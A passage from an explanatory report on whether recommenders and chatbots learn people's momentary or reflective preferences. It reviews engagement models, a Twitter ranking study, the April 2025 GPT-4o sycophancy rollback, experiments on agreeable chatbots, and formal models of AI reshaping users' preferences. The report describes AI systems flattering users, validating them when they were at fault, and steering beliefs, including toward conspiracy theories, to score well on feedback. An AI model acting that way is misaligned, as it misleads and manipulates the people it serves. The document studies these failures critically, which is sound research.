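$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

and the expected length of the session is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't open it if the expected benefit is negative.

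Suppose $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. The company can raise $p$, for instance by choosing videos that end on a cliffhanger.

| $p$ | Videos per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a session would cost her 4, so she stays away) |

If the company treats longer sessions as a sign of a happier user, it will keep raising $p$ until she gets nothing out of the app. If it raises $p$ any further, she abruptly quits, having been one of its heaviest users.

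The company can't tell from session length alone that she is benefiting less. It could also get her to watch 14 videos by leaving $p$ at zero and making the videos interesting for longer, and her benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. Sometimes a change raises both $p$ and the value of the videos. If each video is worth $1.5 + p$ to her, her benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when she watches about 12 videos, then falls to zero at about 24 videos, where sessions are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to about 12 videos.

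The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. It also assumes that the woman can predict how a session will go before she opens the app. If she underestimates the pull of the videos, she may keep coming back to sessions that leave her worse off, and the company won't get the warning that her quitting would have given.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

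*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. Around the time of the study, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

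The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. People still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but they preferred the recent ones among political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The extra time therefore came with almost no improvement in how people rated the tweets overall, and with lower ratings for political tweets.

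The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but attacks on the other side were about as common. Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

People might not endorse that on reflection. A quick survey answer is still a present preference, even if it takes more thought than a click. The small pool of tweets may also have distorted the result, since the algorithm had picked about half of them and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group.

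### Training on what people ideally want

A recommender can also learn what people wish they wanted. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first answer and another to predict the second. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and most got a personal recommendation from the remaining ten. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model recommended different articles.

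| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Both sets of models used the same learning method and the same record of how people reacted to other articles. They differed in the question people answered during training. This is the best evidence here that a learner doesn't have to end up learning people's momentary wants. The models given examples of the other target learned enough about it to change which articles people read and how they felt about what they read.

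People gave their ratings right after reading a single article, and everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it. Someone may also say that a personal finance article made her better off just because that is the respectable answer. The researchers could have checked by asking again a month later, when she would know whether she had used any of the advice.

### The GPT-4o update

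In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes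 favor agreeable answers.

Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

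OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The button data are a plausible cause, but the account doesn't show how much of the problem they produced. It also isn't evidence of a simplicity bias, since users may just have rewarded agreement. The buttons mostly record what people think of an answer when they first read it, so they rarely capture whether people later regret the advice.

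In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches, ask volunteers to try some models early, and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests looked good.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy before the update. This didn't prevent the problem, because the training rewards favored sycophancy and no launch test checked whether the model followed the rule. Neither account gives figures on how well the later changes worked. Long-term satisfaction also differs from what users would endorse on reflection, since a person can be satisfied after a year either because the chatbot helped her or because she got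 used to being flattered.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people

Sycophancy is common among chatbots, though GPT-4o was an extreme case. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51 percent of cases.

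To measure the effect of such answers, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and a chatbot's response to it, and the effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

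People nevertheless rated the agreeable responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. Training on those ratings would make the chatbot more agreeable.

In the live experiment, everyone talked to either the agreeable chatbot or the other one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first raised people's confidence and how much the second lowered it. A third group that only thought about the conflict for the same length of time would have given a baseline. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation. Asking a month later who had apologized, and whether people were glad they got the advice, would have given them some evidence about reflective preferences.

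One clue is that, in the conversations, the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Users have less to reflect on if a chatbot only repeats their own side of a quarrel.

### Simplicity, profit or missing data

A deployed system can produce crude results for at least three reasons. The learner may have settled on a simple target, the company may have chosen a metric that suits its business, or the data may contain too little about what people would endorse.

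Milli and colleagues point out that advertising gives social media companies a reason to keep people on their sites. But the interests of companies and users don't always conflict. Some platforms have found that using survey answers in their rankings helps them retain users. In an experiment that Milli and colleagues cite, moving hostile posts lower in Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much users liked and shared posts. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, even a company with no interest in profit drives its user's benefit to zero, because it treats behavior as preference.

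A shortage of survey data seems to matter a great deal. Platforms ask people what they want to see but get far fewer answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict and optimize for. When Khambatta and colleagues collected plenty of answers about ideal preferences, ordinary models could learn from them.

Scarce data can also give a simplicity prior more influence. If the account of what the woman wants on reflection is 200 bits longer than the account of what she wants now, and saves one bit on each survey answer but nothing on her clicks, it would take almost four years to make up the difference at one survey answer a week.

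The Twitter feed and the GPT-4o update can be explained without a simplicity bias, though. Engineers chose Twitter's ten kinds of engagement when they could have used a shorter list, and OpenAI deliberately added the button signal. To separate the causes, a company could keep its ranking model the same and replace a million clicks with a million considered answers from users about what they want to see. If the feed stopped serving people's impulses, the data had been the problem. If it kept serving them even though the answers favored other content, it would be worth checking whether the model had favored patterns that were easier to learn.

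### When the system changes the person

So far the woman's preferences have stayed the same while a company tried to learn them. But a year of watching the feed may change what she wants, and a system that learns from her will then be learning preferences it helped shape.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover preferences that change. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, the chances that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

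A designer then has to say which $\theta$ should judge each step. Over $H$ steps, three obvious choices are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

The first evaluates every step by the person's initial preferences, the second by their preferences at that step, and the third by their final preferences.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to see them, so each showing is worth −100 to him. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each showing is worth 100. Doing nothing from the start scores 0. The totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step are as follows.

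| Steps | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

His initial preferences imply that the AI should never do it. His final preferences imply that it should, even if there is only one step. Under his current preferences, the initial discomfort is worth it only if the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

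These objectives resemble what developers already do. Carroll and colleagues compare training recommenders on clicks over time to optimizing for current preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to optimizing for final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would move further toward final preferences. It could penalize answers that users come to regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing users until they were satisfied.

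A shorter planning horizon removes some of the incentive but creates other problems. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose misleading headlines, because its objective leaves out the trust users lose later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Relying on initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that acts on his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

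Bob's story could also run in reverse. He starts out believing in conspiracy theories, the AI shows him good evidence against them, and he resents it at first but is later glad. The numbers in the table stay the same, though most people would now approve of what the AI did. As with the planner-reward pairs that fit the same behavior, the formal structure doesn't determine which preferences should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI did reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, by 20 percent on average, for at least two months.

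Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each. One treats a single privileged $\theta$ as the correct standard, and they include extrapolated volition here. A designer must justify the choice of $\theta$, and an AI serving the privileged preferences may still lead the person away from them, as with the poet. The most cautious objective allows only actions that every reachable version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, which leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy for Bob.

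### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant could also affect its user by remembering her too faithfully. In a mathematical model, Tomašev and colleagues suppose that society's norms drift at speed $v$ and that each user's values follow them at a learning rate $w$. The user's assistant keeps updating its picture of her values at rate $\lambda$, and pulls her toward that picture with strength $\alpha$. In the long run, her values lag behind the norms by

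$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the paper's default values, $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = \alpha = 0.1$, the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04. Raising the pull $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast ($\lambda = 0.5$), the lag falls from 0.08 to 0.048.

Users in the model rely less on an assistant as its picture of them becomes outdated, but sycophancy can hide how outdated it is. Without sycophancy, a gap of 0.5 between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them lowers the probability of use to 29 percent. If sycophancy conceals 80 percent of the squared gap, the probability is 78 percent.

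The model has been tested only in simulations, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The assistant can offer only the user's past values, so it inevitably slows the user's adaptation when norms are changing. Users also do better the closer they are to current norms. If a society became crueler, a woman whose assistant reminded her of her old kindness would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims, but a designer who used the model to choose an assistant would be making an ethical claim.

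### Shaping the person who judges

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose limits on how. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being subject to several constraints. The one closest to this report's question is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened during the interaction, and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end of it. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how strongly the person would have preferred some readily available alternative by that point, and $\varepsilon$ is how much of that dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

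A system could satisfy this constraint by shaping the person who judges. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he has no objection to how he became one, so $D_{\text{refl}}$ is zero. The constraint uses later preferences as a proxy for reflective ones, but the system may have produced those later preferences.

Two of the other constraints are meant to limit this. Epistemic integrity requires that the person's factual errors not grow, at least where they affect what the person wants. That would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false, but not the woman if a feed made her stop caring about being rested without telling her anything untrue.

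Bounded influence is more relevant to her case. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have if they used the system with those expected under some baseline, such as not using it. It limits the difference at each step and the sum of the differences over time. A small enough limit would stop the feed from changing her preferences much. But because the differences add up, a lasting change counts more toward the limit than a temporary one, so a therapy app that permanently cured someone's fear of flying would do worse by this measure than one whose effect wore off in a week.

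The constraint also compares averages. If a feed had an even chance of making her love videos or loathe them, her expected preferences might be the same as without it, and the measured influence would be zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one, and acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when they are already addicted.

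Another safeguard would be to let people judge a system after some time away from it. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 US election in which researchers randomly assigned some people to lose access to Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. A similar experiment could ask people, after a month's break, whether they endorsed how the service had changed them. They would answer without the feed's immediate influence, though they might still have tastes it had given them.

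The experimenters could also tell her how the change came about. She might not mind learning that she loved opera because a recommender had kept playing it to her, but she might reconsider if she learned that the feed had shown her upsetting videos on lonely evenings because she watched longer then. Her judgment would be better informed, but a system that had shaped her for years could also have taught her not to mind being manipulated. She could guard against this by deciding beforehand which changes she would accept, but then she would be judging every change by her initial preferences, including changes she had never had a chance to understand.
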